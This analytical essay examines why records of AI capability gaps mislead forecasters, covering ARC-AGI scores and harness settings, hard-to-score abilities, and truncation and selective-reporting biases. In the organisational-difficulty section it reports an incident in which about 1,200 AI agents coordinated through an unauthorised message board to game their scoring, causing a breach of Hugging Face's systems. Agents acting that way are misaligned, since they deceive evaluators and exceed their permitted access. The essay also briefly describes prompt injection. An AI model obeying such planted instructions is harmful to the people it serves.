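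When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best models scored 0.5% or less. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that preserves its reasoning between moves. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The table combines these results with ARC Prize's later scores and the figures Faisal gives for the standard setup.

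| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard setup | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The three versions of ARC-AGI provide a small test of whether closing one capability gap predicts closing the next. When GPT-5.6 came out in July 2026, it scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, so its success on the older benchmark did not mean it could already handle the unfamiliar games in the newer one. A forecast that the ARC-AGI-3 gap would also close soon would have been right within two months, though only for some developers' models. In November, the company Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Small, which scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55%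 on ARC-AGI-3.

### When the weakness is in the test setup

The two columns of scores differ because of the harness, the software that gives a model memory, tools and a way to act during a test. OpenAI's engineers investigated the harness in July 2026 because GPT-5.6's low score puzzled them. The model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished the game Pokémon FireRed but could barely play these simple games.

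OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies two causes. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so in a long game the model also lost its early discoveries.

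The engineers switched on two settings that OpenAI already used in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. On the public games, GPT-5.6's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. (The 7.8% in the table comes from a separate set of unpublished games.) OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. If that is right, the gap between GPT-5.6 and the average tester fell from 34.7 points to 9.7, so about 70% of the apparent gap came from the harness.

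OpenAI had an obvious interest in showing that its model was better than the leaderboard suggested. But ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra on unpublished games with and without preserving its reasoning, and the model scored 37 points higher with the reasoning preserved. Preserving it was also cheaper, at about $19,000 for the full test instead of $26,000.

The harness explains only part of the rise in scores in 2026. Scores in the standard setup also rose from 0.5% to 62.7% between March and September, and most of that improvement must have come from the models. Changing the harness raised scores without any new discovery or training, because the models already had the ability and a setting had hidden it. A forecaster who counts such a case as a closed gap learns very little about weaknesses that remain when a model has its full memory and tools.

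This doesn't always favour the sceptic, because some gaps that still look open may be artefacts too. OpenAI's engineers say they traced low scores on another public benchmark to a harness that dropped the model's reasoning. Before using an open gap as evidence of a lasting weakness, a forecaster should check whether anyone has tested it with a good harness.

Deciding what counts as a fair harness is harder. Before launch, the foundation paid researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried them on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that hand-built strategies don't transfer to unfamiliar games. But neither game was among the three the researchers had worked on, so the harness did transfer to one of them.

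Scores on the public games are also easy to inflate. NVIDIA (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on them with agent software that NVIDIA first used to speed up code for graphics chips. The foundation does not treat public-game scores as a measure of progress. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% by replaying human moves.

OpenAI's two settings contain no strategy for the games, so they aren't hand-built in this sense, and ARC Prize now publishes scores for both kinds of harness. Scores with the best available harness are more useful for forecasting what an AI system could do in the world, since that is the setup people will deploy. The standard setup is more useful for comparing models under identical conditions. The choice can even change the ranking, as Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard setup but loses to it when both keep their reasoning.

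### Did attention close the gaps?

The timing fits the claim that publicity and pr money turned the ARC puzzles into a training target. Language models gained five percentage points on the first set in four years, and then o3 gained about 70 points within months of the million-dollar prize. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the puzzles, says that the 2024 prize triggered an unprecedented acceleration in research. As the money and publicity grew, the time models took to reach 85% fell from five years on the first set to at most 15 months on ARC-AGI-2 and less than six months on ARC-AGI-3.

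But timing alone can't separate the prize's effect from other causes. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) notes that the prize pools grew as interest in the puzzles grew, so some of the attention came before the money. The prize also began in the year when OpenAI introduced models that reason at length, and those models improved at many other tasks, including olympiad mathematics. The prize would look just as effective if general progress in reasoning would have closed the gap without it.

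Puzzle-specific training is better evidence because it shows developers doing what the claim predicts. OpenAI put the public puzzles into o3's training data, the NVIDIA team made new ones, and Gemini had learned the colour code. By the end of 2025, four leading developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI) were reporting ARC scores when they released models, so each had a reason not to fall behind.

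The early years are evidence against the claim. Hundreds of teams competed in 2020, and the best solved a fifth of the puzzles. The prizes were small then, but that doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. Test-time training and long reasoning later raised scores, and the first contestants had no working version of either. Attention probably closes a gap quickly only when a suitable method already exists or is close.

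General models also overtook the specialised ones, which we would not expect if targeting explained most of the progress. In December 2024, o3 beat the contest's best system by 20 points, even at its lower budget. A year later, Claude Opus 4.5 beat the contest winner by about 14 points. The comparison is unfair to the contestants, since the 2025 winner cost $0.20 per puzzle and Opus 4.5 cost $2.20. The commercial models had probably trained on ARC puzzles too, which would make them general systems with some specialised training.

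ARC-AGI-3 is a cleaner example. The best entry in a 2025 preview contest was a small neural network that learned which actions changed the screen and then searched for a winning combination. It scored 12.58% on the hidden preview games. Its makers, Tufa Labs, won another prize in mid-2026 with a very different system, a general language model with few additions. ARC Prize reports that the team credited its gains to better base models and to using images. Some of the team's hand-crafted tools had made the results worse.

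The evidence suggests that general advances in reasoning made it possible to close these gaps, and that attention led to them closing sooner and with higher final scores. It doesn't show by how much. A good test would compare two models that were identical except that the developer had removed every ARC-like puzzle from one model's training data. The closest comparison is between the o3 preview and the released o3, but they differed in too many other ways.

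### What would have happened without the prize?

The gap on the first set would probably have closed anyway. The released o3 already solved half of the set without direct training, and developers were improving reasoning models for mathematics and programming, which they had stronger commercial reasons to do. I would guess, from one imperfect comparison, that closing the gap would have taken at most a year or two longer.

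The contest results depended much more on the prize. A company that sells a general model doesn't need a cheap offline program that solves grid puzzles, and few researchers would have spent a year on one without the money or the recognition. The rise from 24% to 91% is good evidence of what targeted effort can do for a well-defined, checkable task once larger systems have shown it is possible. It would be a poor basis for predicting progress on weaknesses that nobody is paid to fix.

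Without the foundation, ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't exist, and the weakness it measures might never have been scored. The weakness might still have gone away. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had used OpenAI's own coding tool to complete a run of Slay the Spire 2, a commercial game released after the model's training data ended. Models seem to have been getting better at learning unfamiliar games whether or not anyone tested them on ARC-AGI-3. If so, the benchmark's main effect was to add a closed gap to the list that forecasters cite. A similar weakness without a benchmark could have gone away at the same time without anyone counting it.

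Both causation and selection are therefore at work in the ARC series. Causation is clearer in the contest results, and selection in ARC-AGI-3.

### Ideas that don't fit the benchmarks

A popular benchmark also draws researchers away from weaknesses that get less attention. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the harm goes beyond lost research time, because many important ideas in AI began as solutions to other problems and looked uncompetitive at first. If benchmark scores decide which work gets published and funded, ideas that don't quickly raise a score have no way to survive.

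One of their examples is machine translation. Researchers had tried neural networks for it by 1997, but statistical methods scored better for many years, helped by the software and tuning that had built up around them. Neural translation overtook them only after faster hardware, more data and better training methods had arrived from elsewhere. A new approach has to offer a new idea and also match the scores of a mature method, which is hard at the start.

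Lotfi and colleagues accept that neural translation eventually succeeded on benchmarks, so the example shows a delay rather than a permanent loss. Such examples are also a biased sample, since we only hear about neglected ideas that later worked. We can't tell from them how many good ideas disappeared or how many neglected ideas deserved neglect. Even a delay matters for forecasts, because if closing a remaining gap requires an idea that current benchmarks don't reward, a forecast based on the speed of past closures will be too early.

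The ARC Prize shows that organisers can design a contest to reward unusual ideas even when they score poorly. It gives separate awards for papers, and the top paper of 2025 described a network with only seven million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a typical language model. The network scored 8% on ARC-AGI-2, far too low to win on points. Another award went to a method that learns each puzzle without any prior training and scored 4%.

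The foundation is preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027. Faisal reports that it will target what the organisers call the invention gap, meaning tasks that require a new idea rather than applying a known one. This is close to the ability that Benson-Tilsen considers missing from current systems. To test it, the organisers will have to find inventions that a computer can score.

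## Weaknesses that are hard to score

A benchmark can measure a weakness only if someone writes tasks that reveal it and a rule for scoring the answers. Reinforcement learning needs the same two things, so a developer with a good test for a weakness already has much of what it needs to train the weakness away. Checkability, or how easily and reliably someone can judge an answer right or wrong, therefore makes a weakness more likely both to be recorded and to close. This positive covariance pushed the recorded closure rate above the true one in the example of the hundred weaknesses.

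Benchmark designers deliberately pick questions that clearly have an answer somebody can verify, as Esposito and Zhang (2026) point out in *The Benchmark Ceiling*. Benchmarks with longer tasks have the same bias. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* objects that one such benchmark, which rates models by how long their tasks would take a person, contains only precisely specified tasks that a program can check.

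More tests of the same sort don't remove the bias. Esposito and Zhang write a model's score as

score = quality + ξ + ε/B

where ξ is systematic error, ε is random noise and B is the validity of the benchmark. Raising B shrinks the noise but leaves ξ as it was, and ξ includes the effect of tuning a model to a test's format. *AI benchmarking has a Y axis problem* raises a similar worry about indices that merge many benchmarks into one number. The distortions may not cancel out, because selection affects which kinds of benchmark people create in the first place.

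### Competition mathematics

Competition mathematics shows how fast a checkable gap can close. Every answer on the AIME, a qualifier for the American national olympiad, is a whole number, so a program can mark it instantly. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, solved about 13% of that year's problems, according to *OpenAI o1 & Test-Time Compute*. Four months later, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1, which would have placed among the top 500 American students. Reports of o1's score range from 74%, in *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, to about 83%.

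OpenAI credited large-scale reinforcement learning for o1 scoring higher than GPT-4o on the exam. The DeepSeek-R1 experiment is better evidence of the cause, because it followed one model through such training, and that model's accuracy on the same exam rose by about as much.

The International Mathematical Olympiad is harder and requires contestants to write proofs. It sets six problems worth seven points each, and about 8% of contestants win gold (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four problems and scored 28 points, enough for silver. Those systems needed the problems in a formal language, in which a computer can check each step, and took days to find some solutions (Notebookcheck, 2025, *Google DeepMind's Gemini earns gold at the 2025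 International Mathematical Olympiad*). A year later Google's Gemini Deep Think worked entirely in ordinary language and scored 35 points, the minimum for gold. An OpenAI model got the same score. Both models solved the first five problems and failed the sixth (Willison, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*), and either would have won silver with one point fewer.

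The change from formal to ordinary language matters for the argument about checkability because a program can't easily mark a proof written in ordinary language. So in 2025 the models succeeded at something people had to grade. But proofs are still unusually easy to judge, because mathematicians nearly always agree about whether one is correct.

Models improved much less evenly where answers are a matter of taste. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* reports that human evaluators preferred the preview version of o1 to GPT-4o for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but preferred GPT-4o for personal writing. We would expect this if the new training mainly helped with tasks that have right answers. However, this is only one early model, and OpenAI may have put less work into its prose.

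### Benchmarks and what they leave out

In March 2025 a programmer on the forum LessWrong used this difference to criticise a popular way of forecasting AI progress. The forecaster first predicts when models will saturate RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research engineering tasks, then lists the main gaps between those tasks and real research, such as larger codebases and slower feedback, and estimates how long each will take to cross. The person who proposed this method gave a 50% chance of saturation by the end of 2025 and thought AI could plausibly make algorithmic progress five times as fast before the end of 2028. *AI 2027* later used a version of the method.

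The programmer replied that benchmarks and gaps differ by definition. Anything developers can measure in a standard way becomes a benchmark and a target, and whatever they can't or don't measure is left over as a gap. Progress on benchmarks is then a biased guide to progress on gaps, for two reasons:

- When developers work to raise a benchmark score, that score improves more than other measures of the same ability. The gains may spread to similar tests, as practice on one exam helps with another, without reaching work that doesn't resemble an exam.
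- Fast, numerical feedback speeds up research, and people working on an unmeasured weakness don't have it. They may not even know whether a change helped.

A commenter who appears to work at Google DeepMind supports the first reason in *Are the AI labs just cheating?*. The commenter wrote that the company avoids training on test questions but works to raise its scores on notable benchmarks, probably with some overfitting. The commenter thought most benchmarks no longer predicted usefulness well, except newer ones for AI agents.

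The programmer's main example was their own job. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have beaten them in a coding contest, but they didn't think it could do their work unaided for even an hour. They found it hard to say exactly what was missing, but their suggestions included seeing what matters in a messy situation, talking a problem through as a colleague would, and asking what an unclear request means instead of guessing. They made a similar point about the doctoral-level science questions. GPT-4 already knew a great deal of science when it scored barely above chance, and it mostly lacked the other skills a research assistant needs. Someone who saw only the scores would therefore underestimate GPT-4 and overestimate its successors.

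Another participant answered that developers might be right to leave judgement for later. If a company's researchers have more good ideas than time to try them, automating the coding is the quickest way to speed up research. The company can then work on judgement with a faster research team. On this view, a gap could stay open for years because nobody was working on it, and then close quickly.

The definition also makes the claim hard to test. If "gap" means only what nobody has measured, a weakness leaves the category as soon as someone measures it, and no measured improvement could count against the claim that gaps improve slowly. To test the claim fairly, a forecaster would have to list unmeasured weaknesses in advance and keep them all on the list after tests appear.

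### How the remarks of 2025 have aged

The claim that a model couldn't do an hour of a programmer's work soon went out of date. By 2026, according to Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks*, some software tasks that take people weeks seemed to be within reach of AI systems. But Epoch AI's explanation is close to the programmer's own. These tasks have very precise specifications, so a system can keep testing its program against the specification and improving it. Epoch AI adds that real-world tasks seldom have short right-or-wrong answers, even when they involve a lot of reasoning.

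Models have also become less overconfident. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (Kirgis, 2026) compares models' confidence with their accuracy on a web search benchmark. The older GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Haiku were overconfident, while GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.5 Opus were underconfident. When GPT-5.4 reported 25% confidence, it was right about 75% of the time. Kirgis suspects that OpenAI noticed the earlier overconfidence and overcorrected. If so, developers can change how a model judges its own work, but they did so here for a trait that is easy to score.

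Helen Toner's examples of uneven ability, from a talk in October 2025, have aged in a similar way. In one, Gemini was running an online shop and attributed its problems to technical faults, but nearly all of them came from clicking in the wrong place. Kirgis reports that by March 2026, progress on computer-use benchmarks had roughly doubled in six months. Models could more or less operate a computer, but so slowly that a person would still rather do the task themselves.

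The programmer's prediction about timing looks too late. They expected developers to ignore unmeasured abilities until about 2027 or 2028, when it would become clear that raising benchmark scores was not enough. The spread of tests with organisational content shows that benchmark designers, at least, started paying attention to these abilities sooner.

### Four sources of lasting unevenness

Toner gives four reasons to expect AI abilities to stay uneven, and a lack of checkable answers is only one of them.

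Another is whether someone can put the context of a job into text. A codebase is already text, so a developer can give a model all of it. Toner contrasts this with the job of a colleague who manages a research centre's finances at Georgetown University. The colleague has to use several awkward websites, work out which guidance is out of date, and know whom to ask for an exception and whether to email or phone them. None of this is very intellectually demanding, but little of it is written down in one place. A system built to do it at Georgetown would probably need rebuilding for another university.

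Adversaries are a third source. When a team of scientists uses AI, nobody is trying to make it fail, but a company that puts an agent on the open web has to deal with hackers, and armed forces have an enemy who wants to mislead their systems. In one common attack, prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the AI will read. Toner thinks that models are becoming harder to trick, but that a determined attacker can still trick them.

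Toner's last source is physical work, which includes more jobs than it first seems to. Some materials research suits robots, because a machine can mix compounds and measure the results, but other laboratory work involves building a part, finding that it doesn't fit and trying again. Toner describes a senior scientist who could in theory advise on such work by video call, which would make the advising a "cognitive" task by the usual definition. But the advice would draw on decades of handling equipment, and Toner doubts that an AI without that experience could give it well.

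A forecaster who sorted gaps only by how easily results can be checked would miss much of what makes security and laboratory work hard. It is usually easy to tell whether an attack succeeded or a repaired instrument works, but opponents change their methods after each defence, and every laboratory attempt takes time and materials. A system can quickly practise on a mathematics problem thousands of times, but it can't do that with an instrument repair, even with a perfect scoring rule. Toner thinks AI is probably already getting better at handling many of these difficulties.

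### Difficulty that comes from the organisation

In *Harder than the Task*, Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) make a point similar to Toner's example of the university finances. They distinguish technical difficulty, which remains even when a worker has a clear goal, the right information and permission to act, from organisational difficulty, which comes from having to get those things from other people.

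Their example is a human resources employee who must set the official start date for staff who joined through a merger. The calculation is simple, but the answer depends on information from a handbook, a merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. These sources may conflict, some information may be confidential, and a deadline affects whom to ask first. An AI system could produce the right date and still do the job badly by revealing something confidential or skipping an approval.

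Most benchmarks remove these difficulties. The model gets its goal in the prompt, can find whatever it needs, is allowed to take any action, and works in a setting where little changes unless the model changes it. Barres and colleagues checked 522 prominent benchmarks for six organisational features: dependence on other tasks, scattered information, divided authority, timing, conflicting interests and changing conditions. Only 118 benchmarks (23%) included any of these features, 60 of those included just one, and almost none involved work with colleagues.

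These counts rely on a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to classify the benchmarks from their papers, although it had to support every positive classification with a quotation. Two of the authors work at Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with expert-made data and so could gain from demand for new kinds of test. The basic finding is still plausible, because writing a self-contained task is far easier than building a working office around one.

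The lack of tests doesn't show that models are bad at organisational work. Barres and colleagues themselves describe a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 AI agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board to game their scoring, which led to a breach of the company Hugging Face's systems. Coordinating with copies of the same model is probably easier than handling a slow manager or a reluctant supplier. Even so, the agents managed a kind of large-scale coordination that hardly any benchmark covers.

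### Does hard to score mean slow to improve?

Poor scoring can slow training in two ways. The scores may be noisy, or they may be biased. Suppose a grader compares two answers and picks the better one with probability p, making independent errors. The number of comparisons that a developer needs for a given level of confidence is proportional to

p(1 − p) / (2p − 1)²

A grader who is right 60% of the time therefore needs about 43 times as many comparisons as one who is right 90% of the time. If comparisons are cheap, a developer can make up for this noise by paying for more of them. Bias, the ξ in Esposito and Zhang's formula, is worse because it can push the model in the wrong direction. If the grader prefers long answers regardless of quality, extra comparisons train the model to write longer answers.

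Developers have four main ways round the lack of an automatic check, and each deals with some of these problems better than others.

**Model graders and rubrics.** A developer can have a second model do the grading. Experts first write a rubric, a list of specific things a good answer should do. The grader decides whether the answer meets each item, and the total becomes the reward in reinforcement learning. Replacing one vague judgement with several narrower ones makes the grading more reliable, and using a model makes it cheap enough to repeat many times. But the experts have to know what to put on the list. The programmer on LessWrong could tell that Claude was a poor colleague but couldn't say what it lacked, so a rubric would leave those qualities out.

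*A Bear Case* predicts that reinforcement learning will not generalise much beyond fields with easy verification, and that feedback from AI graders will bring a fixed improvement but no continuing growth. It also predicted that longer reasoning would not lead to AI solving mathematics, but AI systems have since solved famous open problems. That is a reason to trust the forecast less, though it doesn't directly refute the prediction about other fields, because mathematics has easy verification. If that prediction is right, scores on rubric-graded work should rise after the first round of training with AI graders and then level off, even as developers spend more on it.

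**Transfer from checkable tasks.** Training on problems with known answers might also teach habits that help on other tasks, such as noticing one's own mistakes. There is good evidence that this happens between similar tasks. Two months after the olympiad, Gemini reached gold-medal level at a university programming contest. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, say this success built directly on the mathematics result. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* found that o1 could also answer everyday puzzles that other models could not, such as whether filling a car with helium would make it float away. However, all these tasks have right answers, and the evaluators' preference for GPT-4o's personal writing suggests that the benefits did not at first extend to tasks without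 them.

*Recent AI model progress feels mostly like bullshit* describes the more mixed experience of a start-up that used AI to look for security flaws. When the company replaced GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, its system made fewer basic mistakes. It also described flaws and judged their severity better. Those qualities are hard to score, and the field has almost no public benchmarks. The reasoning models that followed did much better at mathematics but brought the company no similar gain. That fits the view that training on checkable answers transfers poorly. But those early reasoning models were also bad at working as agents without special software, so we can't tell from the company's experience which problem held them back.

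**User feedback.** Users judge qualities that no program can check, and companies can collect their votes in huge numbers. This should greatly reduce noise, but it doesn't remove bias, because people can reward only what they notice. The commenter on Google DeepMind's practices singled out LMSys, a public ranking based on users' votes, as a benchmark that developers had probably overfitted. Votes also favour answers that please on first reading, but users may take months to recognise bad advice about a business or a research project.

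**Real outcomes.** Many messy jobs eventually have a clear result. Toner describes an experiment in which Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office, choosing the stock, setting prices and dealing with customers. Profit is an obvious score for a shop, and Claude did poorly on it. It didn't take up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, and it sold metal cubes at a loss because it hadn't checked what they cost. But training needs many rounds of attempts, and a shop takes weeks to produce a meaningful profit figure. Running a hundred shops at once would make each round less noisy, but each round would still take weeks.

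A simulated shop would be faster, but it would be useful only if simulated customers behave like real ones. Barres and colleagues say that researchers have not settled whether language models are valid stand-ins for people in such tests. A model trained in such a simulation could learn to exploit quirks of the simulated customers that real customers don't share.

Some hard-to-score abilities have improved. The evidence of improvement is still much better for mathematics and code than for judgement, partly because researchers can measure progress in the first two. Forecasters should expect weaknesses without a good scoring rule to shrink more slowly on average. The size of the difference depends on whether the scores are noisy, biased or just late, which a forecaster can often find out for a particular gap.

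### Unmeasured so far, or unmeasurable?

People sometimes call an ability unmeasurable when nobody has yet tried hard to measure it. Organisational work is an example. Barres and colleagues found organisational content in one of the 49 benchmarks published before 2023 and in 42 of the 129 published in 2026, a rise from 2% to 33%. Some of the increase comes from the indices they used, which now favour tests of AI agents. The rest suggests that designers have started to measure organisational work, which they used to leave out.

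A test can include a difficulty and still leave the weakness unmeasured. If a benchmark requires the model to get approval but reports only one overall score, a low score could mean that the model did the task badly or that it never asked for permission. Barres and colleagues found that benchmarks include organisational features more often than they report separate results for them.

Expert agreement can be enough to test an ability such as research taste, which seems harder to measure because nobody can write down the rule for it. Several researchers could independently rank the same proposed experiments, and if their rankings matched much better than chance, a test could score a model's choices against them. If the experts disagreed, someone could still run the experiments and see which proposals worked. An ability is unmeasurable in a strong sense only when experts don't agree and no later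 outcome shows which judgment was right, and few of the weaknesses that people complain about clearly meet both conditions.

Cost is a more common obstacle. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing a useful test question rises ever more steeply as models improve, because fewer people know enough to write one. They add that a company that builds a good test captures only part of the value it creates for others, so it will spend too little on the test. Their evidence that such experts are scarce comes from micro1, a vendor of expert labour, but the incentive problem doesn't depend on those data. That problem could leave a weakness without a test for years after people know how to measure it.

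## How gaps that stay open drop out of the record

A weakness can also be missing from the record after people have noticed it. People announce a result when a gap closes, so lists of past closures leave out the gaps that are still open. By any given date, gaps that close quickly are more likely to have reached such a list than gaps that close slowly. This effect, called right truncation, makes closures look faster than they are, even if everyone reports honestly and nobody picks gaps for being easy.

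### Why finished cases look fast

Suppose that gaps take six years to close on average, and that an open gap is equally likely to close in any month, however long it has already lasted. Suppose too that people noticed new gaps at a steady rate over the past six years. The chance that a gap noticed a years ago has closed by now is

1 − e^(−a/6)

The average of this over all ages from zero to six years is 1/e, so only 37% of the gaps have closed.

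Those 37% took an average of 1.7 years to close. A gap that people noticed two years ago can be on the list only if it closed in under two years, and newer gaps must have closed even faster. A forecaster who knew only the closed cases would expect the next gap to last 1.7 years, but the true average is six.

It is also hard to tell from the closed cases how wrong the estimate is. The table repeats the calculation for gaps that close faster or slower, with the same six years of observation.

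| True average time to close | Share closed by now | Average time among closed gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 68% | 1.2 years |
| 6 years | 37% | 1.7 years |
| 60 years | 5% | 2.0 years |

If gaps lasted 60 years on average, the ones that had closed would look almost the same as if gaps lasted six. Under these assumptions, the average duration of closed gaps can't exceed two years, however slowly gaps close. The main way to tell slow gaps from fast ones is to count how many are still open.

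The remedy is to count the open gaps too. The time at risk is the time during which a gap was open and could have closed. For a closed gap, it runs from the date when people noticed the gap to the date when it closed, and for an open gap it runs to the present. Then

average time to close = total time at risk / number of closures

In the example, 37 of the 100 gaps closed, after a total of about 62 years at risk. The other 63 have been open for 2.5 years on average, which adds about 158 years. Dividing the total of about 220 years by the 37 closures gives about six years, the true average.

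The formula assumes that all gaps close at one constant rate. Suppose instead that half of them take two years on average and the other half never close. Of all the gaps noticed over a six-year period, 34% would have closed by the end, and the formula would give an average closing time of 6.4 years, which is wrong for both halves. A forecaster could distinguish the two situations by checking the oldest gaps. Of those noticed six years ago, 63% would have closed if there were one constant rate, but only 48% if half never close.

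The rate may also change over time, as it did across the three versions of the ARC puzzles. If gaps in general are closing faster than they used to, the average rate over the whole period will be lower than the current rate, even after the correction.

### Clocks that start late

People often measure how long a gap lasted by counting from the release of a benchmark. Statisticians call this late entry, because AI systems may have failed at the task for years before the benchmark existed, and those years aren't counted.

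Late entry doesn't bias the average if gaps close at a constant rate and designers create their tests at random times. Under those conditions, a gap that has already lasted four years will, on average, stay open for as much longer as a new one. The average becomes biased when designers wait until systems have begun to succeed. They have a reason to wait, because a test on which every system scores zero can't show which system is better.

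Suppose that no system makes any progress on a typical gap for five years, and then scores climb to the human standard within a year. If designers release their benchmarks at the start of the climb, the record will show that gaps close in one year. This is a good forecast for a gap on which scores have started to rise, but it is five years too short for a gap at the start of the period without progress.

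The measured length of a gap can depend heavily on the starting date. The gap on the ARC-AGI-3 games lasted less than six months if we count from their release in March 2026. But GPT-3 scored zero on the much simpler ARC puzzles in 2020 and would presumably have failed at the games too, so the weakness lasted more than six years if we count from then.

Designers don't always wait for systems to show some success before releasing a benchmark. Language models scored at or near zero on both the first ARC puzzles and the ARC-AGI-3 games when these were new. Testing late can also leave quickly closed gaps out of the record, because some weaknesses disappear before anyone has built a test for them. The size of this bias therefore varies from benchmark to benchmark, and a forecaster has to check what systems could already do when measurement began.

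### Benchmarks that have not saturated

A study can avoid truncation by choosing its benchmarks first and then checking how many have saturated. Akhtar and colleagues did this with their 60 benchmarks and found that 31 of them (52%) fell below the threshold for high saturation. A forecaster who had read only about the highly saturated ones would have missed those 31.

Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, a difference that was not statistically significant. If every benchmark saturated at the same constant rate, 43% within two years would imply at least 75% after five. The lower actual figure suggests that some benchmarks saturate quickly while others remain unsaturated for many years.

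There are other explanations. Newer benchmarks may saturate sooner because AI is progressing faster than it was five years ago. A benchmark can also stop being saturated when one model pulls ahead of the rest. None of these figures is a count of closed gaps.

Akhtar and colleagues also found no meaningful difference in saturation between benchmarks with public test questions and those with hidden ones, and concluded that hiding the questions does not prevent saturation. But only four of the 60 benchmarks had hidden questions. If two of those four were saturated, for example, a 95% confidence interval for the saturation rate of hidden tests would run from 7% to 93%. The result therefore can't rule out that hidden questions keep a benchmark useful for much longer, as people often expect because models can't memorise the answers during training.

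They also found that benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, which fits the idea that harder or more original questions last longer. Larger benchmarks were less saturated too, but this follows partly from the formula, because more questions reduce the estimated noise and the same lead then counts as a clearer difference between models.

The sample is still not random. Akhtar and colleagues took benchmarks from developers' reports only if they appeared in at least five reports. They also needed up-to-date scores for several models. A test that developers tried once and abandoned would not have qualified, whether they abandoned it because it was badly made or because their models did poorly.

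### What developers choose to show

Developers are largely free to choose which results to publicise. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded by hand every benchmark in the main announcements for 139 models that 11 leading developers released in 2025. They excluded the more technical model cards and found 231 benchmarks.

Of these benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in a single release. The most popular, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. About 72% of the benchmarks appeared in four releases or fewer, so a rule like the one in the saturation study would have excluded most of them. Developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' scores.

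Choosing which results to announce can create the appearance of progress. Suppose a new model is no better overall than the last one, but its scores on 20 benchmarks change independently, with a mean change of zero and a standard deviation of three points. If the developer announces only the five largest gains, those gains will average about 3.6 points.

Baack and colleagues show that selective reporting would be easy, but they did not measure how often it happens, which would require the scores that developers obtained and did not publish. Developers also have innocent reasons to use different tests. One company may sell a coding tool and another a general assistant, and new benchmarks appear all the time.

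Selective reporting probably distorts the list of open gaps more than the list of closed ones. A gap closes when the best system reaches the human standard, so one developer's announcement is enough to record it, even if ten others don't report their failures. But if every model does badly on a task, no developer has much reason to mention it. Developers also stop reporting tests that have become too easy, as they did with MMLU, so their announcements leave out some old successes too.

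### Failures get publicity too

Other people have reasons to publicise failures. Critics use them as evidence, and a very capable system that can't count the mugs in a photograph makes a good story. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built Google DeepMind's benchmark *Humanity's First Exam*, starting from widely shared social media posts about simple mistakes by leading models. They then wrote new questions, and one criterion was "shock value", meaning that a failure had to look absurd in such a capable system.

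Google DeepMind launched the benchmark with a three-week public contest. The contest offers $50,000 in prizes for more tasks that the best models get wrong (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). It doesn't reward easy questions that models answer correctly, so the failures it collects can't be used to estimate how common such failures are.

A list of current failures also has the opposite flaw to a list of closures. It contains only open gaps, because people remove a failure once models stop making the mistake. Someone who reads only such lists could follow AI for years without seeing a gap close.

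People may also stop counting a gap after it closes because they decide that the task never needed real intelligence. Chess is the usual example. Suppose they remove 17 of the 37 closures in the earlier example for this reason. The estimated time to close then rises from six years to 9.6, although the gaps themselves have not changed. The evidence that people do this is mostly anecdotal. A gap that closed should stay in the count even if the task was easier than people had thought.

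### Old models in new papers

Research papers can make a gap look open after it has closed, because they take time to write and publish. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), Bowman gave an early example. A 2017 paper had shown that automatically adding text to the passages in a reading test could fool AI systems but not people. The best system in that study scored 39 out of 100 on one version of the altered test. A 2019 model scored 69, but later papers still cited the 2017 result as a fact about current systems.

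Bowman also looked at ten papers on the limitations of language models from a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, from 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%. A reader who set the latest successes against the failures in the latest papers would have been comparing different generations of models.

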